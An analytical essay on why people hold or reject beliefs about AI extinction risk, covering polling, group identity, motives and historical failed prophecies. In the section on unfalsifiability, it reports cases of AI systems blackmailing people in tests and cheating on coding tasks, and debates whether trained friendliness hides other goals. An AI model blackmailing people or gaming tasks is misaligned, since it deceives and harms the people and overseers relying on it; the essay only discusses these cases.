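A norm against sounding alarmist can filter out bad arguments, so it isn't always a bias. Machine learning has a long history of excited predictions that failed, and researchers who ask for a working example before believing a dramatic claim will usually be right. This rule works less well for a danger that produces no clear example until it is too late.

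People concerned about AI risk have tried for years to explain why others are sceptical. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) classified types of scepticism, analysed their root causes and compared them with scepticism about other scientific subjects. He also suggested ways to reduce scepticism among AI researchers. In doing so, he assumed that the sceptics are the ones who are mistaken, which is the point in dispute.

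Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, teachers and students at Boston University who disagree with each other about AI, give a more even-handed account. In a 2026 essay, they argue that writers, artists and academics on the left often accept weak arguments against AI. They think it is natural and "probably rational" to adopt criticisms that people in one's network endorse, especially when those people are respected. But they add that opposing AI has also become a way to show moral seriousness, and that anyone who breaks with the consensus can expect a pile-on. If so, informational and normative influence would both be pushing these people to oppose AI.

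The essay is mainly about whether AI is useful, bad for the environment or built on theft, and relates only indirectly to extinction. It also doesn't survey the people it describes. Someone who has often told friends that AI models are overhyped parrots can't easily add that later models may kill everyone. Such people may therefore reject the extinction argument because accepting it would mean admitting that the companies' claims about the technology are partly right.

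People can also reject a view because they dislike the group that holds it. An essayist in The Point, who reports being very different in temperament from many of those who worry about AI, calls Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story "frankly awful" and adds, "I am disinclined to trust bad novelists". The essayist also distrusts people too easily charmed by wealth, noting that the disgraced cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was a generous funder of the field. Outsiders who can't check the technical arguments have to judge the people making them, but how well someone writes is poor evidence of whether they are right about AI.

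### The word "doomer"

Some people concerned about AI risk object to the label "doomer" because it turns a conclusion into an identity. Someone who puts the risk at 30% based on the evidence they've seen can say 20% next week without embarrassment, but someone known as a doomer, with friends who are doomers, may find it harder to change their mind. The essayist Paul Graham argues more generally that people can't have a fruitful argument about anything that has become part of their identity, and thinks this is why discussions of politics and religion go so badly.

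The label "doomer" is also vague. Some people use it for anyone who puts the risk above about 80%, and others for anyone who thinks the risk is worth worrying about. By the looser standard, the 51% of researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey who put the risk at 10% or more might all be doomers, although many of them disagree with Yudkowsky about nearly everything.

Those who keep using the word reply that they need some name for a movement that spends tens of millions of dollars a year on political advocacy. "AI safety" no longer identifies the movement, because it also covers people working on quite different problems. Yudkowsky has promoted "AI notkilleveryoneism", which has not caught on. Some critics say they would gladly switch if those concerned about extinction agreed on a better name.

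This reply is a reason not to drop all names, but it doesn't justify an insulting one, because "AI pessimist" is just as short. A polite name would still divide people into camps, though. British campaigners for women's votes adopted "suffragette" after a newspaper coined it to belittle them, which took away much of the insult without weakening their commitment to the cause.

People concerned about AI risk also label their opponents. Yampolskiy lists "AI Risk Denialism" among his paper's keywords, and a sceptic who is called a denier has as much reason to hold more firmly to their view as a concerned person who is called a doomer.

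The claim that labels harden opinions would be easy to test. Researchers could ask people for their p(doom), tell a random half of them that their answer makes them "doomers" or "sceptics", and then show everyone the same evidence against their view. If labels do harden opinions, the people who received one should change their estimates less.

### Has the issue become partisan?

Political parties are the largest groups that might shape opinion on AI extinction, and there is good US polling on them. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers from 2023 and 2026. Liberals were slightly less concerned than conservatives in 2023, but by 2026 their odds of being concerned were about twice those of conservatives.

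Other recent polls vary in their questions. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology’s effect* describes a survey about the possibility of any technology ending the human race. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline 1* (2026) reports whether people think AI is risky for society. Politico polled 2,064 adults in mid-September 2026, just after several current and former Anthropic employees had warned that AI could kill everyone. Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество* gives that poll's party totals, and Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) gives its figures on pausing AI development. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a survey, taken a few days later, about how serious the risks are.

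| Opinion | Date | Liberals or Democrats | Conservatives or Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned about AI ending humanity | 2023 | 42% | 45% | −3 |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity | 2026 | 61% | 44% | 17 |
| Concerned about any technology ending the human race | Feb–Mar 2026 | 46% | 37% | 9 |
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society | July 2026 | 85.2% | 84.2% | 1 |
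| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | Sept 2026 | 70% | 61% | 9 |
| AI development should pause | Sept 2026 | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| AI's risks are very serious | Sept 2026 | 53% | 29% | 24 |

(The first two rows divide people by ideology and the others by party or vote.)

The size of the partisan gap depends on the question. Nearly everyone agrees that AI is at least somewhat risky, but the parties differ clearly on whether the risk is "very serious". Blaze Media reports that in the Politico poll, 17% on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Most of the difference came from people who saw a "significant" risk, 26% on the left and 17% on the right.

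These answers also don't measure p(doom). Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% may be very concerned, because a 1% chance that everyone dies is a large risk.

Older studies mostly found conservatives more worried. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) summarises earlier research in which older people, less educated people and conservatives were more apprehensive about AI. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) also found Republicans more negative than Democrats, but *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) found that party was unrelated to any of its measures. These studies asked about AI in general, but together with the newer polls they suggest that conservatives have gone from being more worried than liberals to less worried within a few years.

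Politics can explain such a quick swap more easily than a stable difference in temperament, such as conservatives being more fearful of new things. An Axios Harris poll that The Washington Times (2026) describes found that Republicans and Democrats had similar views of AI companies in 2024. Since then, Democrats' views have become much more negative and Republicans' more positive, as a Republican administration has promoted the industry and removed earlier federal oversight.

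Democrats may have been taking cues from their party, but the change of government may also have given them a reason to worry. The danger from AI depends partly on whether anyone will control it, and Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats now have less confidence than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI. A Democrat who trusted the previous government but not this one could reasonably raise her estimate of the danger without learning anything new about AI.

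The swap also counts against applying Kumar and colleagues' account too broadly. Among ordinary liberals, hostility to AI and worry about extinction seem to have grown together, whereas worry should have fallen if hostility led people on the left to dismiss extinction as hype. The account may still fit some academics and writers, who have argued in public that AI is overrated.

Concern about extinction isn't yet a reliable sign of someone's party. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports that the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon headlined the same forum on controlling AI in September 2026. In April, voters favoured the Democrats over the Republicans to handle AI by 51% to 46%, a lead within the margin of error, according to Fox News (2026). Supporters of the two parties differ more on subjects the parties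 have disputed for longer. In YouGov's survey on technology, they differed by 9 points on the end of the human race and by 36 points on harm to the environment.

Most voters also don't feel strongly about whether AI will cause extinction. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, discusses a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. Only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters, left AI out of their top two. Few people can be losing friends over a subject they care so little about, so identity-protective cognition probably has little effect on the general public yet. That could change quickly if the parties take clear positions on extinction.

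### Gender, work and religion

In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, gender was the only personal characteristic that consistently predicted opinion. Women were more concerned about AI and more likely to think that its risks outweigh its benefits. Clearer Thinking, which studies reasoning and psychology, also found that women were more concerned, as were more spiritual people, but both effects were very modest. It found no significant effect of politics on overall concern.

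Together, the characteristics in Clearer Thinking's model explained 8% of the variation in concern about AI. Knowing them all would reduce your typical error in guessing a stranger's level of concern by only about 4%. The model combined 16 worries about AI, so these characteristics may be better predictors of concern about extinction alone.

Having worked in technology makes little difference to people's concern about extinction. In YouGov's technology survey, 43% of people who had ever worked in the industry were concerned about a technology ending the human race, compared with 41% of all adults. This gives little support to the idea that technical people are complacent, although many people in this category have never worked on AI. In an older YouGov poll, 63% of people who often used AI tools were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never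 used them. Using the tools may have alarmed people, or people who read a lot about AI may be more likely both to try it and to worry.

None of these surveys measured personality traits such as openness or conscientiousness, so the guesses that readers and organisers made about the participants in the adversarial collaboration remain untested.

### Would informed people look any different?

The main difficulty with all this evidence is that informed trust would also produce a strong correlation between group and view. Nearly all cardiologists correctly think that smoking damages the heart, yet all the mechanisms of group influence probably operate among them. They trained together, read the same journals and have friends in the profession, and one who denied the link would quickly lose standing.

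A cardiologist's trust in her colleagues ultimately rests on studies that outsiders can check, which track whether many thousands of patients get ill. Neither camp in the debate about AI has comparable evidence about extinction, so members are less likely to find out if their group is wrong. This is a reason to give less weight to agreement within either camp, but it doesn't show which camp is wrong.

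Researchers could use MATS admissions to separate some of the mechanisms. The program's admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's, according to Transformer, so it must turn away many applicants who were almost good enough. Researchers could ask all applicants for their p(doom) when they apply and again two years later, then compare those who just got in with those who just missed. Both groups wanted to join, so selection could not explain a difference that appeared later. Half of those admitted could give their second answer anonymously and the other half under their own names. Higher estimates from the named half would suggest that some of them were saying what their colleagues wanted to hear. If the admitted group had become more worried and its two halves agreed, researchers would still need to find out whether the trainees had learned something true or had only heard the same arguments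 more often.

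## Do some people need a distinctive catastrophic view?

Trust in colleagues and fear of their disapproval can spread any opinion through a group, whether optimistic or pessimistic, but they don't explain why a group would resist people who nearly agree with it. One possible reason is that an extreme forecast holds the group together.

Suppose 40 people meet every week because they think AI has a 90% chance of killing everyone, while computer scientists at the local university put the chance at 10%. If the 40 accepted the lower estimate, they would have little reason to keep meeting, and each would lose some friends and the feeling of having seen what others missed. They may therefore resist milder versions of their own view, perhaps more strongly than they resist flat denial, because nobody would confuse them with people who deny the risk.

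Several writers have made parts of this argument about AI. Violet Hour, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses people who predict doom and say it would be a huge relief to be wrong. Violet Hour thinks these people would be glad to learn that things will turn out well, provided their forecast was reasonable when they made it. But they may not want to learn that their reasoning was bad all along, because then their projects might be less worthwhile, and their community less impressive, than they thought. So even pessimists can have "convenient beliefs". Violet Hour doesn't claim that pessimists generally reason worse than others, and notes that there are plenty of incentives to hold rosy beliefs. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, says there are incentives for gloom too.

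This would explain why several concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration who lowered their estimates attributed the change to governments' new interest in AI rather than to a mistake of their own. But they may have cited that interest because it was what changed their minds.

*Consider chilling out in 2028*, a 2025 post on the online forum LessWrong, describes something closer to a need for a catastrophic view. The writer's father thinks that people who can't face their own death project that fear onto the world and turn plausible concerns into existential ones. In his view, it then matters more to them "that the problems are existential than that they're solved". The writer doubts that the fear is always about death, but thinks the explanation is partly right.

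### Wanting to belong and to stand out

In 1991 the psychologist Marilynn Brewer proposed that people have two opposing needs, to belong and to be different. Her optimal distinctiveness theory predicts that fairly small groups with clear boundaries suit people best, because the members are like each other and unlike everyone else. In experiments, she and Geoffrey Leonardelli divided people into arbitrary groups, and those who thought they were in the minority felt more attached to their group. If the theory is right, members should grow uneasy when a group gets too big or its boundaries become unclear.

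Psychologists also study individuals' need for uniqueness. Some people mind being like everybody else more than others do, and this could draw them to rare opinions. Roland Imhoff and Pia Lamberty invented a conspiracy theory about smoke detectors, then told some participants that most people believed it and others that few did. Participants who were already prone to conspiracy theories found it more convincing when told that few people believed it.

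The same experiment could be run with p(doom). Researchers could tell a random half of a group of people worried about AI risk, truthfully, that the median AI researcher puts the risk at 10%. People who treat other people's opinions as evidence should move towards 10%, while people who need a distinctive view should move away from it.

Both ideas explain why someone would hold an unusual view better than why they would hold a gloomy one. Someone who wants to stand out could just as easily believe that AI will abolish death by 2035. Something else must explain the appeal of catastrophe in particular, perhaps temperament or the arguments for it.

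Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. *Crisis and Sensemaking* gives the example of someone who speaks in public against their own opinion and then shifts that opinion towards what they said. It also points out that Aesop had much the same idea in his fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour.

Someone who has told a newspaper that AI will probably kill everyone may find it harder to abandon that view than someone who has only held it privately. Some people have also acted on the belief. According to *Consider chilling out in 2028*, people in the community say there is no point in saving for retirement and ask whether it is ethical to have children. Anyone who has stopped saving for retirement because of a forecast has a strong motive to avoid finding out that the forecast was foolish.

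The experimental evidence for dissonance is weaker than the theory's fame suggests. In 2024, David Vaidis and colleagues reported a replication across dozens of laboratories in which students wrote essays against their own opinions. Their opinions shifted towards the essays, but students who felt free to refuse shifted no further than those who did not, although the theory predicts that they would shift considerably more.

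### Giving up the name "AI safety"

Landau-Taylor (2025) writes in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that most of the concerned first called themselves "AI safety" advocates. Then people with smaller worries, such as misinformation and biased algorithms, adopted the phrase, in his view to borrow the authority of the scientists who had warned about extinction. The concerned switched to "AI alignment", but the same thing happened and they dropped that too. Yudkowsky's "AI notkilleveryoneism" was meant to be a name that nobody else could take.

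An optimal distinctiveness theorist might see a group trying to stay distinct by changing its name each time outsiders adopted it. Landau-Taylor gives a simpler motive, that people concerned about existential risk didn't want to risk being misunderstood or fight publicly over a name. Suppose a campaign against sewage starts using the name of River Safety, a charity that teaches children to swim. The charity might well rename itself so that donors know what they are paying for, even if its swimming teachers have no wish to be distinctive.

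People who need to be distinctive should feel threatened by newcomers who share their worry but hold it more mildly, while people who only want to be understood should welcome them. By Landau-Taylor's own account, people worried about AI collected endorsements from well-known scientists, including Hinton. They were delighted to have Hinton's support, although he regards 10% as a reasonable estimate of the risk, far below Yudkowsky's.

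The dispute over policy is a better example of people resisting a milder version of their view. Landau-Taylor reports that some of the concerned want laws that make AI models meet safety benchmarks, while others denounce this as "safetywashing" because such laws suggest that present techniques are good enough. But the critics don't need a psychological reason to object, just as an engineer who thinks a bridge is about to fall doesn't need one to be dissatisfied with a lower speed limit on it.

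Landau-Taylor also describes the rationalist community giving up a flattering belief. The community, which grew up around Yudkowsky's essays, originally cared less about AI than about training people to think better. Members hoped this training would make them extremely competent in all areas of life. It didn't, and the movement had abandoned the idea by about 2017. If members held on to whatever beliefs set them apart, they should have kept this one.

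*Consider chilling out in 2028*, written by someone who joined the community in 2011, describes the same hope fading but adds that no other shared hope replaced it, leaving only the aim of avoiding doom. If that is right, the catastrophic view may matter more to members than it used to, because it is most of what they still have in common. This is one former enthusiast's impression, though a well-informed one.

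### Have people always expected the end?

Critics often compare concern about AI with earlier fears that did not come true. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (April 2026) lists nuclear war, pollution and resource depletion, overpopulation, and global warming, and concludes that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply".

The history in Palladium's essay doesn't fit very well with the idea that people have a standing need to believe that technology will bring catastrophe. If they did, they should have been predicting one for as long as technology has been changing quickly. The essay finds no popular fear of technological catastrophe in the early Industrial Revolution or in the late 19th century, when trains and electric light were transforming daily life. A few intellectuals worried that Britain and other industrial countries would run out of coal, but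 the public took almost no notice. The first popular fear of this kind came after the First World War, when nearly every commentator in the West began to worry that ever more powerful weapons would destroy civilisation.

People therefore started to fear technological catastrophe just after technology had killed on a scale that nobody alive had seen. They were also right, as Palladium grants, that weapons would keep getting more destructive. They tried to prevent the disaster, and their fear helped to produce the League of Nations and a treaty limiting warships, which would be odd if they needed the danger to continue. On the other hand, Palladium says that older Christian movements that expected the Last Judgement had very similar effects on their believers, so the need may have existed earlier and been expressed through religion.

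Landau-Taylor also says that, among people concerned about AI, the leading thinkers are less attached to short timelines than the rank and file, and that Yudkowsky has spoken against timelines altogether. He offers no survey to support the comparison. He sees the same pattern in early Christianity, where the Apostles were careful to say that nobody could know when Christ would return, but their followers expected to see it themselves. He thinks the same happened with Marx and his followers. If some people do need a dramatic shared forecast, the need seems to be strongest among followers.

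The record of failed predictions does count against some forecasts, but it depends on how confident they were. Suppose someone had given each of Palladium's four earlier catastrophes a 10% chance, and the four were independent. The chance that none of them would happen was

$$0.9^4 \approx 66\%$$

so this person has no reason to be embarrassed. Someone who had given each of them 90% would have expected four escapes in a row only once in 10,000 times. The comparison is therefore awkward for people who are nearly certain that AI will kill everyone, and says little about the median researcher's 10%. It also has a built-in flaw where extinction is concerned, because nobody would be around to record a prediction of extinction that came true.

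Both writers accept that the comparison can't settle whether a particular apocalyptic claim is true. Landau-Taylor says such patterns don't bear directly on that question, and Palladium says each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should judge separately.

### What happened when the flood didn't come

*When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, is the most famous evidence that people cling to a catastrophic view against the facts. The three psychologists and their paid observers secretly joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife. She expected that a great flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before.

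No saucers came. According to the book, Martin then received a message that her group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood, and followers who had been avoiding reporters began calling them. The psychologists concluded that committed believers who have each other's support respond to a failed prophecy by believing more strongly and recruiting more. Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance became famous partly through this story.

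In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) uses the researchers' own notes, which an archive in Michigan had recently unsealed, to argue that the book's central claims are false. The group had been recruiting eagerly for months. Charles Laughead, a physician and one of Martin's two most important followers, had sent announcements to editors, and a magazine for UFO enthusiasts had printed them. Early in December, Martin spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell her a cemetery plot. On 18 December, after a first saucer had failed to arrive, she lectured an air force sergeant for an hour and a half. The psychologists treated the salesman's visit as part of a period with little recruiting and the sergeant's visit as an example of the new zeal.

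The belief didn't last either. The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told the editor of another UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. Her later followers published 24 volumes of her teachings, and Kelly found no defence of the prophecy in any of them.

The observers had also taken part in the events they were studying. Members revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". On the night the prophecy failed, Riecken told Laughead that he was losing his faith, and Laughead replied with a speech about having given up too much to doubt, which the psychologists took as confirmation of their theory. Another observer pretended to receive messages from extraterrestrials.

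Baggio and Amouroux (2026), in *When Criticism Fails*, accept that *When Prophecy Fails* may contain distortions but reject Kelly's further charge that its authors knowingly misled readers. They quote notes in which Riecken repeatedly tells members that he has no messages for them. They also think his sarcastic remark about one of Martin's messages, made at four in the morning, may show only that he was tired and bored. This is a fair defence of Riecken's character, but showing that the researchers were sincerely mistaken does little to support their original finding.

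Later studies had already cast doubt on that finding. Kelly cites research on a Pentecostal group, a Baha'i group and the Jehovah's Witnesses, in which failed predictions mostly led to less enthusiasm or less recruiting. *When Rituals Fail* adds the Millerites, who expected the world to end on a particular day in the 19th century, and many of whom left the movement when it didn't.

Martin and the Laugheads gave up the forecast but kept the beliefs about aliens and their messages that had produced it. If people concerned about AI resembled them, some would leave the movement after a missed date, and the rest would keep the general fear while saying less about the date. That is much less dramatic than the lesson people usually take from the book, and many sensible forecasters also keep a theory after getting the timing wrong.

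### Could anything prove them wrong?

Many people who are concerned about AI risk give no date for a catastrophe. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, criticize the most pessimistic case for making no clear predictions. They are replying to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which argues that present training methods will give AI systems alien goals and that a powerful enough system with such goals will kill everyone.

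Barnett and colleagues ask what the theory predicts about systems that already exist, rather than demanding to see a hostile superintelligence first. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour is weak evidence of friendly goals, because companies trained the systems until they behaved that way. Barnett and colleagues object that one could dismiss anyone's good behaviour this way. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office could be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence.

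Barnett and colleagues also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares do accept bad behaviour as evidence. An online appendix to the book lists cases in which AI systems blackmailed people in tests or cheated on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues think these look like human vices rather than alien drives.

Counting bad behaviour heavily and good behaviour lightly can be consistent. Suppose Rosa thinks there is a 20% chance that a system is dangerous. She expects a dangerous system to misbehave in 20% of tests and a safe one in 5%. Her estimate rises to 50% if the system misbehaves in a test, but falls only to about 17% if it behaves well.

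But small reassurances add up. After ten independent tests with no misbehaviour, Rosa's estimate should be about 4%. If it is still 20%, she should explain why. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that the tests aren't independent, because a system that has learned to seem friendly will pass all ten for the same reason. They could be right, but then they should say what evidence other than friendly behaviour would reassure them.

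Some concerned people have said what would lower their estimate of the risk. In the adversarial collaboration, the median concerned participant said that a theoretical solution to alignment would bring their estimate down to 2%. So the charge may fit a particular book better than the whole camp.

Barnett and colleagues also call the book's method "more theology than science", because it consists of long reasoning about immensely powerful beings that don't exist, explanations in parables, and a stark final choice between perfect success and extinction. Only the last of these bears on distinctiveness, because such a choice leaves no room for a moderate position. Barnett and colleagues think there is plenty of room for one. Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but far too weak to conquer the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through a similar stage, in which people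 can notice problems and correct them.

In replies on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader argued that some dangerous behaviour won't appear until systems are very capable, and that when researchers do produce it in a laboratory, critics call the set-up artificial. Another thought the word "alien" was a distraction, because a superintelligent human with ordinary selfish wishes would be dangerous too. If that is right, whether blackmail is a human vice makes little difference to the danger.

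A claim about something that can happen only once is hard to test in advance, whatever the emotional needs of the person making it. Sceptics' claim that AI will never threaten humanity is similarly hard to test. Barnett and colleagues themselves expect that problems will show up in weaker systems and that companies will fix them. That is easier to check, which counts in its favour.

### A date to check

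*Consider chilling out in 2028* suggests that many very clever people in the community may carry pain from infancy, before they had words or a sense of time. On this account, they can't see the pain directly, so it colours how they see the whole world. When others agree that the situation is horrifying, it feels a little like comfort but doesn't heal anything, so the next account has to be more horrifying still. The piece compares the result to a looping sound that seems to rise in pitch for ever.

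This explains escalation better than distinctiveness does, but there is no direct evidence for it. The post acknowledges that people concerned about AI have a real problem to worry about and some sound logic, and that trauma may not explain their concern. It still comes close to Bulverism, which is explaining why people are wrong before showing that they are.

The writer therefore asks people to wait until January 2028, when it should be fairly clear how much of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid AI progress, has come true. If the world still feels much as it did in mid-2025 but the alarm has kept rising, the writer wants the community to pause and consider whether its fear has other sources.

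The first reply to the post objects that most people the commenter knows with fairly short timelines expect the critical period to be around 2032 to 2037, so a quiet 2028 would hardly surprise them. The arithmetic supports this. Suppose someone gives AI catastrophe a 50% chance overall, of which 5 points fall before 2028. If nothing has happened by then, and they have learned nothing else, they should be at

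$$\frac{0.50 - 0.05}{1 - 0.05} \approx 47\%$$

Someone who had put 30 of the 50 points before 2028 should drop to about 29%. So the date is a serious test for people who expected disaster very soon, but it barely tests anyone else. The test would work much better if each person wrote down now what they expect to see by January 2028, and how much they would change their estimate if they don't see it. The writer invites something like this by asking readers to help distinguish a distorted forecast from one that failed because people acted on the warning.

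### Does it fit the people who worry?

Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the most obvious difficulty for the claim. They shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and were already among the most distinguished computer scientists before either warned about extinction. Neither owed his career or his friends to the AI safety community. The 10% that Hinton calls reasonable is also exactly the median in AI Impacts' latest survey, so it does little to distinguish him from other AI researchers. Bengio has said that he was slow to take the danger seriously partly because he wanted to feel good about his work, a motive that favored dismissing the risk.

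A defender of the claim could answer that they have gained a new distinction as inventors who regret their invention, and may be right. But if the theory says that obscure people worry because belonging to the group makes them special, and that famous people do so because of the distinction they gain by warning others, it is hard to imagine anyone whose worry would count against it. The theory would then be unfalsifiable in the way that Barnett and colleagues complain about.

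The claim also assumes that the concerned would have nothing left to do if they agreed with the moderates, but a 10% chance of extinction is more than enough to justify a movement. In a discussion of *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, one of the concerned welcomes debate between people who think the risk is extremely high and people who think it is medium-sized, because it can reveal their different assumptions. The same commenter rejects the idea of waiting until one is 95% sure before acting. Someone with this view could lower their estimate of the risk from 90% to 10% and keep doing the same work.

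Some people also become less worried about AI, and some of them leave the AI safety movement. In *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence*, daveshap recalls joining the movement a couple of years before ChatGPT and writing a book whose premise was much like that of today's "Doomers". He now criticises them on the internet. He replaced one unusual position with another, so a need for uniqueness could explain why he joined, why he left, or neither.

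Sceptics can also enjoy standing apart, since being the calm person among frightened people is as pleasant as being the only one to notice a danger. Of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award, LeCun is the only sceptic. In Politico's September 2026 poll, most people on both the left and the right saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity, so in many American households someone who dismisses the risk entirely is now in the minority.

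## Who gains from playing the risk up or down?

People on both sides often accuse their opponents of having something to gain, because money, jobs and publicity are easier to trace than a need to feel distinctive.

Andrew Ng, in an undated Halloween letter in his newsletter, The Batch, lists what some people who know AI well might gain by warning of human extinction. Companies that train large models can press governments for rules that burden their competitors, including those who release models openly. Entrepreneurs can attract investors, because a technology that could destroy the world must be worth a lot. Warnings are also an easy way to get attention, and they let companies and politicians present themselves as saviours. Finally, anyone who sells help with AI regulation gains from having more of it. Ng says a prominent backer of SB-1047, a 2024 California AI safety bill, had a conflict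 of interest of this kind.

He also says he has seen people start with mild statements, get some attention or praise, and gradually become more alarmist. After a few steps, they feel they have to stay consistent with what they said before. For example, a professor who tells a reporter that the risk is 5% may get no reply. If the same professor later says 20%, that might bring an invitation to a panel, where it would be awkward to go back to 5%.

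Ng concedes that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, so he usually prefers to argue about a policy's effects, such as whether it would stifle open-source AI, which he says he strongly supports. That preference is wise, because his own list could easily be applied to him. He runs a company that teaches people to build AI, and strict rules on open models would hurt a cause he cares about.

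### Reasons to stay calm

The most obvious motive for dismissing the risk is money. An engineer whose shares would pay off her mortgage has a reason to hope that her work is safe, and this affects what she believes. If she worries anyway, her employer's press office would probably rather she didn't tell a journalist, which affects only what she says.

Pride may matter as much as money. The clearest example is Bengio, who has said he was slow to worry partly because he wanted to feel good about his work. *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, quotes him as adding that he "didn't want to think too much about it". This evidence is unusually direct because Bengio is describing himself, but he said it after changing his mind, and people who change their minds often describe their old opinion as a weakness.

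Another motive is denial. Meindertsma, the founder of PauseAI, discusses it in a published conversation with Ivanov, a psychotherapist who treats people working on AI safety. Ivanov's mother told him she wanted to believe he was wrong. Meindertsma often meets people who half agree with him but would rather not look into the subject because it sounds so bad. Other people, like the essayist in The Point who distrusts bad novelists, are put off by the people who warn about the risk.

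Meindertsma and Ivanov admit that people worried about AI risk have coping mechanisms and delusions too, and that the other camp's are easier to see. In their conversation, for example, Ivanov says that AI safety is "a lot of fun" and that he wouldn't swap it for any other job, which gives him a reason to keep thinking it matters. Meindertsma has the opposite incentive. He cried every few days for about two months when the danger first felt real to him, and he enjoys campaigning far less than his ordinary job in software.

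The evidence for these motives varies a good deal.

| What might sway people | Direction | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that burden rivals | Up | Ng's observations |
| Investors, attention, playing the saviour | Up | Ng's observations and some market data |
| Praise and consistency | Up | Experiments on other subjects |
| Salary and shares | Down | A comparison of podcast guests |
| Pride in one's work | Down | Bengio's account of himself |
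| Denial, dislike of alarmists | Down | Anecdotes |
| Optimism bias, illusion of control | Down | Many experiments on other subjects |

Koçak and colleagues compared podcast guests and found that speakers from industry were less pessimistic than academics. That fits the salary motive better than it fits Ng's list, which would lead one to expect more alarm from industry.

In the best-known experiment on consistency, from 1966, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser found that Californian householders who had agreed to display a tiny sign about safe driving were far more likely to accept a huge, ugly one later. Follow-up studies have mostly found smaller effects, and the experiment measured what people agreed to do, not what they believed.

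### What optimism bias covers

Optimism bias is the tendency to think that one is less at risk than one's peers of cancer, divorce, car accidents and other misfortunes. Psychologists have found it many times, although simple arithmetic may explain part of it. If ten people in a group of 100 have a 41% chance of getting some illness, and the other 90 have a 1% chance, the average is

$$0.1 \times 41\% + 0.9 \times 1\% = 5\%$$

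so 90 of the 100 can truthfully say that their risk is below average.

It is also unclear whether optimism bias applies to extinction, which would kill everyone. The bias could easily lead every AI company to believe that its own systems are safer than its rivals', which can't be true of them all, but that doesn't mean people are too hopeful about humanity. The neuroscientist Tali Sharot points out that people who are optimistic about their own lives are typically pessimistic about their country's future. If people think about AI in the same way, optimism bias gives little reason to think that sceptics underestimate the danger to everyone, and the accompanying pessimism about society might even lead people to overestimate it.

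The illusion of control is the tendency to expect more success than one's influence over events justifies. In an experiment by Ellen Langer, office workers who had chosen their own lottery ticket wanted more than four times as much money to sell it as those who were given one at random. A 1996 review covered 53 experiments on the illusion, but Joowon Klusowski and colleagues later ran 17 experiments and found that having a choice rarely made people more confident of a good result. AI developers also differ from lottery players because they have some control over what they build, though whether they have enough is disputed.

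PauseAI relies heavily on normalcy bias, the tendency to carry on as usual in an emergency. It reports that about 80% of people show signs of this in disasters, and that survivors of the attacks on the World Trade Center waited six minutes on average before starting to leave. These observations come only from emergencies that turned out to be real, and leave out people who behaved the same way during false alarms.

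### Lying, marketing and self-deception

An accusation about motives can mean several things. Suppose a man sells chilli sauce with a skull on the label. If he knows the sauce is mild, he is lying. If it is hot and he emphasizes this because customers like it, he is marketing. He may also have convinced himself that it is the hottest sauce in the country, without ever tasting another, because he wants it to be true.

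Lying, marketing and self-deception would each lead to different behaviour. A liar contradicts his public warning in private and drops it once it starts to cost him money. A marketer tells different audiences different things, depending on what sells. Someone who deceives himself says the same in private as in public, and may go on saying it long after it has stopped benefiting him. In these respects he behaves like someone with an honest and well-founded belief. One would have to see how the two treat unwelcome evidence to tell them apart, so it is much easier to clear a person of lying than of self-deception.

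Anyone who calls talk of extinction a sales pitch has to assume that investors take it as a sign that AI is powerful but discount the danger. A skull on a bottle's label likewise helps sell the product only because buyers don't quite believe the warning. If they thought one bottle in ten contained cyanide, sales would collapse.

### A resignation before payday

The events of September 2026 allow a rough test of these motives. Jacob Coxon, who is 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. On 8 September he announced his resignation on X, saying that the companies were "gambling with our lives". According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he was leaving the industry.

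Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Anthropic's employees receive their first shares after six months and that Coxon left after four. He told her that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Someone who only wanted money would have waited for the shares, so his early departure is good evidence that he meant what he said, although nobody has reported how much the shares were worth.

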